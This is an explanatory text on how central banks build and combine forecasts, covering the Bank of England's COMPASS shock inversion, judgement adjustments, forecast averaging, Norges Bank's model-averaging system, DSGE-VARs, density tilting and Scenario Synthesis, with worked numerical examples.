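Faust thought that central banks need models for three conflicting purposes. One is to sharpen economists' intuition about unusual events, such as a rise in productivity that may or may not last. A model used for this has to be simple enough to understand. DSGE models do this well, and some of the first uses of SIGMA were for this purpose.

Another purpose is forecasting, which benefits from a great deal of information. Modellers can improve a DSGE model's fit by adding shocks and sources of delay, but this makes the model harder to understand and less useful for training intuition. Faust also noted that a simple average of many forecasts often beats both any single forecast and more sophisticated ways of combining them, so there is little reason to expect the best forecast to come from one coherent model.

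The last purpose is to keep a record of the bank's usual view of the economy, so that policymakers discuss successive forecasts in similar terms. Faust suspected this was among the most important uses of the Federal Reserve's large models. This purpose is a good argument for having one central model, but that model need not give the best forecasts or be the best tool for thinking through an unfamiliar shock.

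Faust concluded that changing DSGE models to serve all three purposes would probably do more harm than good. In 2007, after he wrote, Smets and Wouters showed that a DSGE model could compete with Bayesian VARs, which weakens the case for his doubts about how well such models fit the data. His point about averages does not depend on those doubts, because even a good DSGE model may forecast better when combined with other models.

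### Errors that come together

A bank with separate models can give its committee consistent figures and a clear explanation if the staff record their assumptions and reconcile the results. But the staff will find it harder to judge how errors in the forecast relate to errors in the estimated effect of policy.

Suppose price pressure in the invented economy is 2 and the bank plans a rate gap of 3. The staff expect an inflation gap of 0.5, or 0 if the bank raises the rate by another point. But there is a 20% chance that interest rates have become less powerful, so that each point lowers inflation by 0.3 points instead of 0.5. In that case the inflation gap will be 1.1 under the planned policy, and the extra point will reduce it only to 0.8.

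The forecast is then wrong by 0.6 points and the estimated effect of the extra rise by 0.2, both for the same reason. Staff who took a 20% risk of error from each of two models and treated the risks as unrelated would put the chance of both errors at 4%. A single probability model that allowed for interest rates having a weaker effect would give the correct figure of 20%. Staff with two models can get the same answer by working out how a weaker effect would change both results, but they have to think of that possibility themselves.

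## Imposing outside forecasts and judgement on a structural model

Staff can make a structural model reproduce almost any forecast by adding the right shocks to its equations. A central bank can therefore take its forecast from surveys, statistical models or judgement, and still use the structural model to explain that forecast and estimate what a different interest rate would do.

### Add-factors

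In older models, staff imposed outside forecasts and judgement with add-factors, which are numbers added to the result of an equation in particular quarters. Suppose an equation predicts that consumer spending will grow by 1% in each of the next two quarters, but staff expect shoppers to bring purchases forward to avoid a tax rise. They might set an add-factor of 0.5 for the first quarter and −0.5 for the second. Forecast spending growth becomes 1.5% and then 0.5%, and the change feeds into the forecasts for output, jobs and imports. Intercept corrections are one kind of add-factor.

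The Bank of England kept a version of this method for some equations when it introduced COMPASS in 2011. *The Bank of England's forecasting platform* (Burgess, Fernandez-Corugedo and colleagues, 2013) describes a separate set of backward-looking equations that extend the COMPASS forecast to other variables, for example by working out unemployment from total hours worked. Staff can adjust these forecasts by changing an equation's residual, the part that the equation leaves unexplained.

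Add-factors are harder to use when people in the model plan ahead, because staff have to decide whether those people know about the adjustment. In BEQM, households and firms in the theoretical core ignored forecasts from the equations fitted around it, so they did not react when staff changed those forecasts. In COMPASS, staff impose every judgement as a shock to the model itself and can choose whether households and firms anticipate it.

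### Estimating the current state of the economy

Before working out future shocks, staff need a starting point. Official statistics do not include some of the variables in a structural model, such as the output gap. The Kalman filter estimates them by combining the model's prediction with the latest data:

*estimate = prediction + k × (data − prediction)*

*k = variance of prediction error ÷ (variance of prediction error + variance of noise in the data)*

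Suppose the model predicted an output gap of 1% for this quarter and a business survey implies 3%. If the two are equally reliable, *k* is 0.5 and the estimate is 2%. The model then uses that estimate to predict the next quarter, and the calculation repeats when new data arrive. A second calculation, called the smoother, uses later data to revise the estimates for earlier quarters. The 2013 version of COMPASS used 15 data series to estimate all of its variables together in this way.

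### Solving for the shocks

A model with one equation shows the next step:

*x(t) = 0.5 × x(t−1) − 0.2 × r(t) + e(t)*

Here *x* is the output gap, *r* is the rate gap and *e* is a shock. The output gap starts at 2 and the rate gap is zero. Without shocks, the model predicts output gaps of 1.0 and 0.5 for the next two periods. Staff have seen strong surveys and expect 1.6 and 1.2.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 |
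|---|---|---|
| Model's forecast | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Staff forecast | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Shock needed to match the staff forecast | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Staff forecast if the rate gap is 1 in both periods | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Effect of the higher rate | −0.2 | −0.3 |

The shock in period 1 is 0.6, the difference between 1.6 and 1.0. In period 2 the staff forecast is 0.7 above the model's, but half of the first shock, 0.3, carries over, so the second shock is 0.4. Keeping both shocks and raising the rate gap to 1 gives the staff's forecast under tighter policy.

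The effect of the higher rate does not depend on the shocks. Writing out period 2 in full shows why:

*x(2) = 0.25 × x(0) − 0.1 × r(1) − 0.2 × r(2) + 0.5 × e(1) + e(2)*

The interest rates and the shocks are in separate terms, so the shocks cancel when staff subtract one forecast from the other. The higher rate would also lower the model's own forecast by 0.2 and 0.3.

This would not hold if interest rates had a stronger effect in a boom. Suppose the effect of a 1-point rate gap were −0.1 times the previous output gap instead of always −0.2. The higher rate would then lower the output gap in period 2 by 0.18 in the model's forecast and by 0.24 in the staff's. COMPASS is linear, but Burgess and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of interest rates on consumption may vary in practice, because the share of households that cannot borrow probably depends on the state of the economy.

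The Bank of England calls its routine an inversion because it works backwards from the forecast to the shocks. Policymakers find it easier to give a view on GDP growth than on the size of a productivity shock, so staff usually enter the growth figures and the software calculates the shocks needed to produce them. The routine treats the growth figures as certain.

The Bank still works this way. *Tools for endogenous monetary policy analysis* (Alati, Arazi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Bank's forecasts draw on many models and on judgement. Staff therefore first find the shocks that reproduce a forecast in one structural model, then calculate what other policies would do. Because people in the model look far ahead, staff extend the three-year forecast until the economy returns to its long-run path, which takes 10 to 15 years. This means the shocks depend partly on assumptions about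 years that the committee never discussed.

### Different shocks behind the same forecast

A model with many shocks can usually reproduce a forecast in many ways. Suppose staff want to raise the output gap by 0.6. A one-standard-deviation demand shock raises output by 0.4% and inflation by 0.2 points. A favourable one-standard-deviation supply shock raises output by 0.2% and lowers inflation by 0.2 points.

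| Shocks used | Size in standard deviations | Change in output gap | Change in inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand only | 1.5 | +0.6 | +0.30 |
| Supply only | 3.0 | +0.6 | −0.60 |
| Smallest combination | Demand 1.2, supply 0.6 | +0.6 | +0.12 |

The output forecast is the same in all three rows, but inflation rises in two and falls in the other. The last row gives the combination with the smallest sum of squared shocks, measured in standard deviations. An appendix by Burgess and colleagues describes this option and another that changes the existing shocks as little as possible, which preserves the explanation behind earlier judgements. If there are too few shocks to hit every target, the software finds the closest match. Some shocks can't affect a given target at all. For example, world demand in COMPASS depends only on its own past and its own shock, so no British shock can affect it.

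The choice of shocks mattered in an experiment Burgess and colleagues ran with a model that includes banks. They imposed the same rise in the gap between risky and safe interest rates in two ways. When they used only shocks to banks' net worth, household consumption rose, partly because such shocks shift resources from banks to households. Lending, GDP and inflation all fell further when they also used shocks to the quality of firms' capital. They preferred the second version because it was closer to what had happened in the financial crisis.

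Staff may need several shocks to stand in for one thing the model leaves out. In a slump, for instance, firms may keep workers on but give them less to do. COMPASS does not include this behaviour. Staff can reproduce the fall in output per hour with a negative productivity shock, but that would also raise firms' costs and prices, which does not fit this explanation. They can offset this with another shock that reduces firms' profit margins.

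### Conditional forecasts and structural scenarios in VARs

The same choice arises in VARs. Daniel Waggoner and Tao Zha showed in 1999 how to calculate the probability distribution of a VAR's forecasts when some variables must follow given paths. Suppose forecast errors have a standard deviation of 10% for oil prices and 0.5 percentage points for inflation, with a correlation of 0.4. If staff assume, without specifying why, that oil will cost 10% more than the VAR predicts, the inflation forecast rises by 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2 percentage points.

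Forecasters use this method widely. *Large Bayesian VARs for Binary, Censored and Count Variables* (2025) applies it to the probability of a US recession up to the end of 2028 and measures the effect of each scenario as the difference between the conditional and unconditional forecasts.

The method can mislead when the assumed path is for the interest rate. In the invented economy, the standard deviation is 1 for price pressure and 0.5 for policy shocks. Suppose staff assume a rate gap 1 point higher than expected and use the VAR to find the most likely shocks behind it. Price pressure then accounts for 0.9 points of the rise and policy for 0.1, so the inflation forecast goes up by 0.1 points, which doesn't help a committee that is thinking of raising rates.

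Juan Antolín-Díaz, Ivan Petrella and Juan Rubio-Ramírez proposed structural scenarios in 2021 to deal with this. As *Conditional Forecasts in Large Bayesian VARs with Multiple Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2024) explains, the user chooses which shocks drive the scenario, and all the others keep their usual distribution. If only the policy shock drives the scenario, inflation in the example falls by 0.5 points. The user still specifies paths for variables such as the interest rate, which is easier than specifying unobservable future shocks. But the VAR now needs assumptions that separate the shocks from one another.

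The explanations also differ in plausibility. A policy shock would have to be two standard deviations to produce the 1-point rise, while a price shock would have to be only two-thirds of a standard deviation. *Conditional projection methods for large-scale Bayesian VARs* (2026) provides measures of this plausibility for a VAR with 37 US variables and ten identified shocks, and finds that the predictions depend on which shocks are chosen.

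Bank of England economists found that the choice affects accuracy too. In *Evaluating UK point and density forecasts from an estimated DSGE model*, Fawcett, Körber and colleagues (2015) re-estimated COMPASS for each quarter from 2000 to early 2013, using only the data available at the time. They then made its interest rate follow the path that markets expected, and fixed the paths of the exchange rate, government spending and the world economy.

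When they used the Bank's usual shocks, which attribute the interest rate path mostly to policy, the forecasts became less accurate at almost all horizons. Letting all the model's shocks explain the same paths improved the forecasts of GDP growth up to two years ahead and those of inflation at almost all horizons. After the crisis, markets expected lower interest rates than COMPASS predicted. Treating the lower rates as extra stimulus implied stronger growth, when COMPASS was already forecasting too much, whereas treating them as a sign that markets expected a weak economy implied a lower growth forecast, which proved more accurate.

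The more accurate method treats the market path for interest rates partly as news about the economy, so it cannot replace the other method for estimating what would happen if the committee chose that path for its own reasons. A bank that publishes a forecast based on market rates therefore has to decide whether it wants the best prediction or an estimate of the policy's effects.

### Anticipated and surprise shocks

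When people in a model plan ahead, the required shocks also depend on what those people know. Suppose:

*x now = 0.5 × expected x next quarter + shock*

Staff expect *x* to be 1 in each of the next two quarters and 0 after that. If every shock comes as a surprise, people always expect *x* to be 0 in the following quarter, so both shocks have to be 1. If people know the whole path in advance, their expectation that *x* will be 1 in the second quarter adds 0.5 to *x* in the first, so the shocks only have to be 0.5 and 1.

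Surprise shocks are easier to compute, because staff can solve for them one quarter at a time. Anticipated shocks affect every earlier quarter, so the software has to solve for all of them together. Burgess and colleagues describe anticipated shocks as the Bank's default for judgements, usually over 12 quarters. People in the model then expect what the staff expect. In the experiment with bank lending, GDP fell faster and further when households and firms anticipated the whole rise in borrowing costs than when each quarter's rise surprised them.

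The Bank made an exception for the interest rate. Staff used surprise policy shocks to put COMPASS on the rate path that markets expected, and treated these shocks as modest interventions of the kind Leeper and Zha had defended. They did this partly by convention, since the Bank's earlier models had used the same method. Announced departures from the policy rule can also produce extreme results. In the Riksbank's model RAMSES, a long period of announced higher rates could cause a very large fall in inflation or, in some cases, a rise.

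Neither a series of surprises nor an advance announcement describes a market path well. Investors already expect the path because it comes from their own trades, yet under the first assumption people in the model are surprised by it every quarter. Treating the path as announced avoids this inconsistency, but, as Wang points out, estimating the effects of announced paths from data usually requires evidence on several kinds of policy shock.

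### When the required shocks are too large

The size of the shocks shows how far the staff's forecast departs from the model's. In the one-equation example, shocks of 0.6 and 0.4 would be unremarkable if their standard deviation were 0.5. If it were 0.2, the first shock would be three standard deviations, and the staff would need a very good reason for their forecast.

A long run of shocks with the same sign is a warning even if each shock is small, because independent shocks rarely have the same sign for long. Staff who need such a run to produce their forecast do not believe what the model implies about that variable.

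They may be right not to. After the location shift in the earlier example, staff would have to add a shock of 1 in every period to keep the inflation forecast at its new average, which amounts to correcting the constant in the equation.

The names of the shocks can mislead. Models like COMPASS often explain large movements in wages with a "wage mark-up" shock, which in theory means that competition in the labour market has changed. Burgess and colleagues do not think competition changes sharply from one quarter to the next, so they advise staff to look for another cause. The effects of something missing from the model often appear as several shocks that move together.

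If staff know what caused a movement in the data, they can sometimes remove its effect before running the model. When value added tax rises, for example, they can estimate how much the increase added to prices, subtract that amount from the inflation data and run COMPASS on the adjusted figures. Otherwise the filter would attribute the rise in prices to some other shock and carry that shock's effects into the forecast.

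### Evidence on judgement

Testing whether judgement helps is difficult because forecasters rarely publish their models' unadjusted predictions. Stephen McNees obtained unpublished material for the United States in 1990, and Michael Clements did so for Britain in 1995. Pedersen (2024), in *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions*, reports that both found that adjustments tended to make forecasts more accurate, but that McNees also found that forecasters tended to adjust too much. An adjustment can be too large and still reduce the error. For example, if a model predicts 2%, the forecaster raises this to 3% and the outcome is 2.6%, the error falls from 0.6 to 0.4 percentage points, but raising the forecast by only 0.6 points would have eliminated it.

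Pedersen's own results, which cover about 270 economists who predicted US growth between 2000 and 2022 for quarters that had already ended, are less favourable to judgement. It improved accuracy for fewer than a third of them. Those who were above the baseline for the first official estimate also tended to be above it for the next two, which suggests that they held on to their first view. However, Pedersen could not see the economists' models and used the median forecast as the baseline. The median already contains judgement, and combined forecasts are usually hard to beat. The result is therefore better evidence of how individuals compare with the group than of how judgement compares with models.

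Fawcett and colleagues compared the accuracy of forecasts from COMPASS, the Monetary Policy Committee and an average of the Bank's statistical models. The committee's forecasts of both inflation and GDP growth were the most accurate less than a year ahead, but the models did better further ahead. Many of the differences were too small to be statistically significant. The committee also had about a month's more data than the models, so its short-term advantage was not all due to judgement.

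Adding outside information to COMPASS is a better test, because the model stays the same. In one version, Fawcett and colleagues added a survey of other forecasters' expectations for growth a year ahead. This made the model's GDP growth forecasts significantly more accurate, and after the crisis they were about as accurate as the committee's. With the survey data, COMPASS attributed more of the recession to lasting shocks, including a permanent fall in productivity, and so predicted a slower recovery. Letting the trend in productivity change over time helped much less. The survey is itself a collection of other people's judgements, but it contained information about the crisis that was missing from the model's usual data.

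In another test, they fixed the first two quarters of the inflation forecast at the figures produced by the Bank's short-term forecasters. This improved COMPASS's inflation forecasts up to a year ahead, whichever shocks they used, but made little difference to its GDP growth forecasts. According to *How did the Bank's forecasts perform before, during and after the crisis?* (2015), a summary on the Bank's staff blog, Bank Underground, the change made COMPASS's inflation forecasts competitive with the committee's over that period.

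Judgement about the more distant future did less well. After the crisis, the committee repeatedly predicted a quick recovery that did not come. It had expected stronger world growth, easier credit, and lower import and energy costs than Britain got. COMPASS also predicted too much growth, so the committee's judgement did not correct the model's main error. The case for imposing outside information is therefore strongest for the next few quarters, because staff have recent data that the model lacks.

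### Adjustments that hide a broken equation

Like intercept corrections, repeated adjustments can hide a wrong estimate of the effect of policy. Suppose the true effect of the rate gap in the one-equation example is −0.1, but the model still uses −0.2. With a rate gap of 1, staff have to add 0.1 to the model's forecast for the next period, and they may attribute the adjustment to strong consumer confidence.

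A rate gap of 3 would require an adjustment of 0.3, which suggests that the cause is the interest rate rather than confidence. Staff will see this pattern only if they record their adjustments, because it is no longer visible in the errors of the final forecast.

Routine forecasting can make such patterns easy to miss. Burgess and colleagues explain that each new Bank of England forecast started from the previous one, so old judgements carried over automatically, although staff reviewed them. A single forecast usually involved several hundred runs of COMPASS. The option of changing existing shocks as little as possible also keeps old adjustments in place. Burgess and colleagues warned that it becomes harder to tell a consistent story as adjustments accumulate. In 2024 Ben Bernanke criticised the Bank's reliance on such adjustments.

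Repairing the equation is not always practical. Policymakers' questions often change faster than staff can rebuild a large model, and a temporary tax change does not justify a new equation. But if staff need the same adjustment in forecast after forecast, they should test it as a change to the model, especially if the committee uses that equation to judge the effect of interest rates.

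## Averaging and blending statistical and structural forecasts

A central bank with a structural forecast and a statistical one can average them instead of forcing one to match the other. The average is often more accurate than either.

### Why averaging helps

Suppose two forecasts are right on average and their errors have the same variance. The error of their simple average then has this variance:

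*variance for the average = variance for one forecast × (1 + correlation between the errors) ÷ 2*

| Correlation between the errors | Variance for the average, if each forecast has 1 | RMSE of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

If the two models' errors are uncorrelated, a miss by one often offsets a miss by the other, and averaging the forecasts halves the error variance. At a correlation of 0.9, the models usually miss in the same direction, and averaging reduces the variance by only 5%.

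Correlated errors limit the gain from averaging more forecasts. If all forecasts have the same error variance and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten forecasts reduces the variance to 0.55 times that of a single forecast, and no number of forecasts can take it below 0.5 times. A bank that already has several VARs may therefore gain more from adding a DSGE model, whose errors are likely to be less correlated with theirs, than from adding another VAR, even if the DSGE model is somewhat less accurate.

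### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Giving the better forecast more weight may improve only slightly on equal weights. Suppose one forecast has an RMSE of 1, the other has an RMSE of 1.1, and the correlation between their errors is 0.8. The best weights are then 73% and 27%, which give the combined forecast an error variance of 0.968. Equal weights give 0.993, which is about 0.025 higher.

Forecasters estimate those weights from past errors, and the noise in the estimates adds roughly 0.968 divided by the number of past forecasts. With 20 past forecasts, the noise adds about 0.05, twice the gain from better weights. The noise would shrink to the size of the gain after about 40 forecasts, or ten years of quarterly ones. It would take longer if errors in neighbouring quarters were related, and the weights would be out of date if the models' relative accuracy had changed in the meantime.

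Equal weights do badly when one model is much worse than the other. If two models have unrelated errors and RMSEs of 1 and 2, the error variance of their average is 1.25, compared with 1 for the better model alone. The forecaster should then use the better model alone or give it most of the weight. Coroneo also cites evidence that Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by its probability given the data, can beat simple averages for inflation.

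### Weighting predictive densities by their record

A predictive density assigns a probability to every possible outcome, so forecasters can judge it by the probability it assigned to what happened. Suppose model A gave the outcomes of the last three quarters probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.25, and model B gave them 0.20, 0.25 and 0.10. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.015 for A and 0.005 for B, so A gets a weight of 75% and B gets 25%. In practice forecasters add the logarithms of the probabilities and call the total the log score.

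Central banks also have to choose how to combine the models' density forecasts. A linear pool averages the probabilities. A logarithmic pool averages their logarithms and then rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two normal densities for inflation have standard deviations of 1 point and are centred at 1% and 3%. With equal weights, both pools are centred at 2%, but the linear pool has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points and the logarithmic pool has one of 1 point. The linear pool's is larger because it includes the disagreement between the models.

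*Weights and pools for a Norwegian density combination* (Bjørnland, Gerdrup and colleagues, 2010) compared linear and logarithmic pools of density forecasts for Norwegian GDP and inflation. The logarithmic pools did better, and weights based on past scores generally did better than other weights. Choosing a single model generally produced poor density forecasts.

A pool of a DSGE model and a Bayesian VAR can be useful because the two may fail at different times. In this invented example, eight quarters in every ten are calm and two are crises:

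| Probability given to the actual outcome | Calm quarter | Crisis quarter | Geometric average over ten quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSGE model | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Bayesian VAR | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Linear pool with equal weights | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The pool scores better than either model because the VAR limits how far the pool's score falls in a crisis. But if a forecaster set the weights by multiplying each model's probabilities over 100 such quarters, the DSGE model would get more than 99.9% of the weight and this protection would disappear. The forecaster can avoid this by choosing the weights that would have given the pool the best score, here about 69% on the DSGE model.

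Pooling also guards against relying on a single model to assess risks. The Bank of England's *The inaugural Macro Modelling for Monetary Policy Forum* (2025) reports advice to combine densities from several specifications, because any one of them can give the false impression that it captures all the uncertainty.

### Norges Bank's System for Averaging Models

Norges Bank began a project in 2006 to improve its short-term forecasts. *Improving and evaluating short term forecasts at the Norges Bank* (Bjørnland, Jore and colleagues, 2008) tested models on data from 1999 onwards, weighted them by performance, and found that combining their forecasts gave better results than using individual models. The bank has used the resulting System for Averaging Models (SAM) since 2008.

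The first version of SAM combined the eight point forecasts with the best records. The staff later added more models and based the weights on full forecast densities. From 2011 they sorted the models into three groups: VARs, factor models that summarise many data series, and simple models based on surveys and other leading indicators. SAM combined the densities within each group and then combined the three results, so adding more VARs did not automatically give them more influence. Aastveit, Gerdrup and Jore (2011) describe the averaging as a hedge against instabilities that forecasters cannot foresee. They found that SAM became steadily more accurate as new data arrived during a quarter.

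*Evaluating real-time forecasts from Norges Bank's system for averaging models* (Jore, 2012) calculates what the 2011 version of the system would have predicted from 2004 onwards with the data available at the time. The table compares the errors of these predictions with those of the bank's official forecasts and of single autoregressions.

| RMSE, percentage points | Official forecast | SAM | Autoregression |
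|---|---|---|---|
| **GDP growth, 2004 to early 2008** | | | |
| One quarter ahead | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Four quarters ahead | 1.37 | 1.46 | 1.71 |
| **GDP growth, mid-2008 to 2011** | | | |
| One quarter ahead | 0.42 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| Four quarters ahead | 1.45 | 2.29 | 2.72 |
| **Inflation, 2004 to early 2008** | | | |
| One quarter ahead | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Four quarters ahead | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
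| **Inflation, mid-2008 to 2011** | | | |
| One quarter ahead | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Four quarters ahead | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The financial crisis explains most of SAM's larger errors for GDP growth after 2008. In October 2008, a month after Lehman Brothers failed, the official forecast already allowed for part of the downturn. Hardly any of the downturn had appeared in the statistics, so SAM's forecast was far too high, and it still was the following March. Averaging could not help because all the models lacked the same information. From the middle of 2009, SAM's forecasts and the official ones agreed closely.

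For inflation, SAM was about as accurate as the official forecasts, but over the whole period it hardly beat a single monthly autoregression. According to Jore, this was because the monthly model often had newer data and SAM's method gave weight to other models even when one was clearly the best. The staff used SAM as an input to the official forecasts from 2008, so the two were not independent, and Jore thinks this made the official forecasts more accurate. The comparison covers fewer than 25 forecast rounds, so the small differences for inflation are weak evidence that one forecast is better than another.

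*A SMARTer way to forecast* (Bowe, Friis and colleagues, 2023) introduced SMART, a more flexible successor to SAM with a richer set of models. SMART averages models by their forecast performance for all the key macroeconomic variables, according to Robstad's *A Smarter way to forecast*.

### DSGE-VARs

A single model can also blend theory and data. Marco Del Negro and Frank Schorfheide proposed one such model, the DSGE-VAR, in 2004. It shrinks the coefficients of a VAR towards the values that a DSGE model implies, whereas an ordinary Bayesian VAR shrinks them towards simple values such as 0 and 1.

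In effect, the forecaster simulates artificial data from the DSGE model, adds them to the real data and estimates a VAR on both. The ratio of artificial to real observations, *λ*, sets the weight on theory. For a single coefficient, if artificial and real observations are equally informative:

*estimate = (λ × value implied by theory + value that best fits the data) ÷ (λ + 1)*

Suppose 100 quarters of real data point to a coefficient of 0.3, while theory implies 0.6. Adding 50 artificial quarters (*λ* = 0.5) gives an estimate of 0.4, and adding 400 (*λ* = 4) gives 0.54. Setting *λ* to 0 gives an unrestricted VAR, and a very large *λ* makes the VAR follow the DSGE model. The forecaster can choose the *λ* that makes the real data most probable, and a low value suggests that the theory fits badly.

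Giacomini cites a 2007 paper by Del Negro and others, which found some evidence that the blend produced better forecasts from 1985 to 2000 than either a strict DSGE model or an unrestricted VAR. Those were mostly calm years for the US economy. In 2015, Giacomini knew of no systematic evaluation of such blends.

The best weight on theory also depends on what the forecast is for. In a 2011 study of bond yields, Giacomini and Andrea Carriero estimated how much weight to give forecasts that impose the theoretical restriction that investors cannot make riskless profits. The restriction was no more useful than assuming that yields follow a random walk when they judged forecasts by squared errors, but it was useful when they judged them by the profits from a bond portfolio.

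A DSGE-VAR is harder to use when the central bank changes its policy rule. The forecaster can simulate the DSGE model under the new rule, but the real data still come from the old one. If *λ* is 1, those data make up half the sample used to estimate the VAR.

### Tilting a density

Tilting starts from a finished statistical density and changes it as little as possible until it meets a stated condition, such as a mean that matches a survey forecast. When the condition is on the mean, the formula is:

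*new probability = k × old probability × exp(τ × outcome)*

The forecaster chooses *τ* to meet the condition and *k* to make the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model allows only three inflation outcomes and its mean forecast is 2%, while a survey predicts 2.3%.

| Inflation | 1% | 2% | 3% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 25% | 50% | 25% | 2.0% |
| Probability after tilting | 12% | 46% | 42% | 2.3% |

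Many other sets of probabilities have a mean of 2.3%, but this one is closest to the model's by a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Giacomini reports that tilting a model of bond yields towards survey forecasts made its forecasts substantially more accurate. However, tilting does not show what caused the higher inflation.

Forecasters can check whether a condition is too far from the original density by calculating the effective sample size, which is roughly the share of the model's simulated outcomes that still count after tilting. It is 84% in the example. In *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk*, Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2025) tilted the Federal Reserve staff's baseline density for 2019 to match a recession scenario. The effective sample size was only 0.6%, so the result depended almost entirely on a few extreme outcomes.

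### Scenario Synthesis step by step

The 2025 paper used tilting as part of a larger method, Scenario Synthesis, which Adrian, Luciani and colleagues (2026) developed further in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*. A scenario from a structural model can explain how a recession might happen but not how likely it is, while a statistical density can give only its probability. The method connects them by finding the weights on the scenarios that best reproduce the statistical density.

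The staff first turn the baseline and each scenario into a density. Scenarios often come only as a central path, so the 2025 paper tilted the baseline density until its median matched the scenario. The 2026 paper shifted the baseline density to the scenario's central path without changing its shape.

Next the staff choose a reference density, which should describe all the risks to the economy. It can come from a survey, judgement or a statistical model. Growth-at-risk models, a common choice, estimate how financial conditions affect the whole range of possible GDP growth, especially the chance of a very bad outcome.

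The staff then combine the scenario densities:

*mixture = α₀ × baseline density + α₁ × density of scenario 1 + α₂ × density of scenario 2 + …*

The staff choose the weights, which cannot be negative and must add up to 1, to maximize the expected misclassification rate between the mixture and the reference. If a statistician receives a number drawn with equal chances from either one, this rate is the average probability that the statistician gives to the wrong source. It equals the sum, over all outcomes, of *f × p ÷ (f + p)*, where *f* is the outcome's probability in the mixture and *p* is its probability in the reference. The rate reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the two are identical.

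| Invented example | Recession | Slow growth | Strong growth | Misclassification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 20% | 50% | 30% | |
| Baseline | 5% | 60% | 35% | 0.474 |
| Downturn scenario | 65% | 20% | 15% | 0.396 |
| 75% baseline, 25% downturn | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.500 |

A small penalty keeps every weight above zero. Without it, a tiny change in the data could move all the weight from one scenario to a nearly identical one. The method can also cap each scenario's weight at that of the baseline, and both papers applied this cap.

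If even the best mixture is far from the reference, the scenarios leave out important risks. The staff can then design a new scenario to cover the missing outcomes. The 2025 paper instead added a "backstop", an artificial scenario with a wide range of outcomes and no economic explanation. A large weight on it is a warning that the real scenarios are too narrow.

The weights are true probabilities only if the scenarios and the reference all come from the same model and the scenarios' assumptions cover every possibility without overlapping. Otherwise, a weight measures how much a scenario helps to match the reference, compared with the other scenarios available.

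### The Federal Reserve's scenarios in 2007 and 2018

In December 2007, when the US recession began, the Federal Reserve staff's baseline showed GDP growing by 1.3% in 2008. Their worst domestic scenario, a credit crunch, showed a fall of 0.4%. Adrian and colleagues (2026) compared these projections with two other forecasts from the time. Economists at the New York Fed, which deals directly with banks and financial markets, had produced a density forecast that implied a 25% chance of falling GDP. The Survey of Professional Forecasters implied only a 7% chance.

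| Weight, % | New York Fed reference | Survey reference |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24 | 31 |
| Credit crunch | 24 | 1 |
| Stronger domestic demand | 24 | 31 |
| Faster growth in potential output | 24 | 31 |
| Three other scenarios together | 5 | 5 |

By effective sample size, the mixture fell 31% short of a full match with the New York Fed's density and 26% short of one with the survey's. The scenarios were not severe enough to match the first fully, or optimistic enough to match the second. The survey gave little weight to the kind of outcome that followed, so its closer match with the mixture does not make it the better guide. The staff had built every scenario with FRB/US, which lacks the bank runs and forced asset sales that deepen a crisis.

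The identical weights in the table come from the rule about the baseline, so they do not show that the scenarios were equally plausible. The rule also worsened the match with the survey. The misclassification rate, which is higher when the match is closer, was 0.469 for the scenario with faster potential growth alone and 0.452 for the mixture.

The 2025 paper used a different reference for 2007, from a growth-at-risk model that economists developed only later. With that reference, the credit crunch had a weight of 8% and the artificial backstop had 27%. The warning that the scenarios were too narrow holds in both papers, but the weight on the credit crunch depends heavily on the reference and on how the densities are built.

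December 2018 was calmer. The 2026 paper used one statistical density from the New York Fed and another from the Federal Reserve Board. It then repeated the New York Fed exercise for growth and inflation together.

| Weight, % | Growth, New York Fed reference | Growth, Board reference | Growth and inflation, New York Fed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48 | 87 | 38 |
| Foreign slowdown | 17 | 2 | 38 |
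| Stronger supply | 15 | 9 | 15 |
| Greater sensitivity to interest rates | 13 | 2 | 3 |
| Recession caused by financial stress | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Supply constraints | not included | not included | 1 |

For growth alone, the mixture came within 4% of a full match with the New York Fed's density. Adding inflation widened the gap to 20% and more than doubled the weight on a foreign slowdown, which combined weaker growth with lower inflation. The New York Fed's density also implied lower inflation than the baseline. A committee that looked only at growth would have seen a different balance of risks.

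### The Bank of England's scenarios in April 2026

In April 2026 the Bank of England published three scenarios for the energy shock caused by the conflict in the Middle East, and no central projection. In Scenario A the shock was fairly brief and did not spread to other prices and wages. In Scenario B energy prices stayed higher and had modest effects on other prices and wages. In Scenario C energy prices rose sharply, stayed high and had much stronger effects.

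Brignone, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Making scenarios add up*, later applied Scenario Synthesis to these scenarios, dropping the rule about the baseline because there was no baseline. They took their reference distribution for inflation a year ahead from a survey of British firms. Scenario B received nearly two-thirds of the weight, Scenario C one-third and Scenario A almost none. Together, the scenarios covered 99% of the risks in the lower, middle and upper parts of the survey's distribution. Without Scenario C, they covered only 87–89%.

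The staff also used a macroeconomic model to calculate an interest rate path for each scenario, and compared the paths with the distribution of Bank Rate implied by financial options. Scenarios A and B together had 60% of the weight and Scenario C had 40%. The mixture covered 94% of the risks in the upper part of the distribution with Scenario C, but only 41% without it. Option prices are an imperfect reference because they also include payments for bearing risk.

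The exercise treated inflation and Bank Rate separately, so the weights do not describe one consistent view of the economy. Brignone and colleagues are extending the method to inflation, growth and Bank Rate together.

### When the average has no single explanation

The mixture for Bank Rate had two peaks, one at a lower rate for Scenarios A and B and one at a higher rate for Scenario C. Its average lay between them, at a rate that was not the model's recommendation in any scenario. The main objection to averaging is that no single account of the economy would produce the result, even though it can be accurate.

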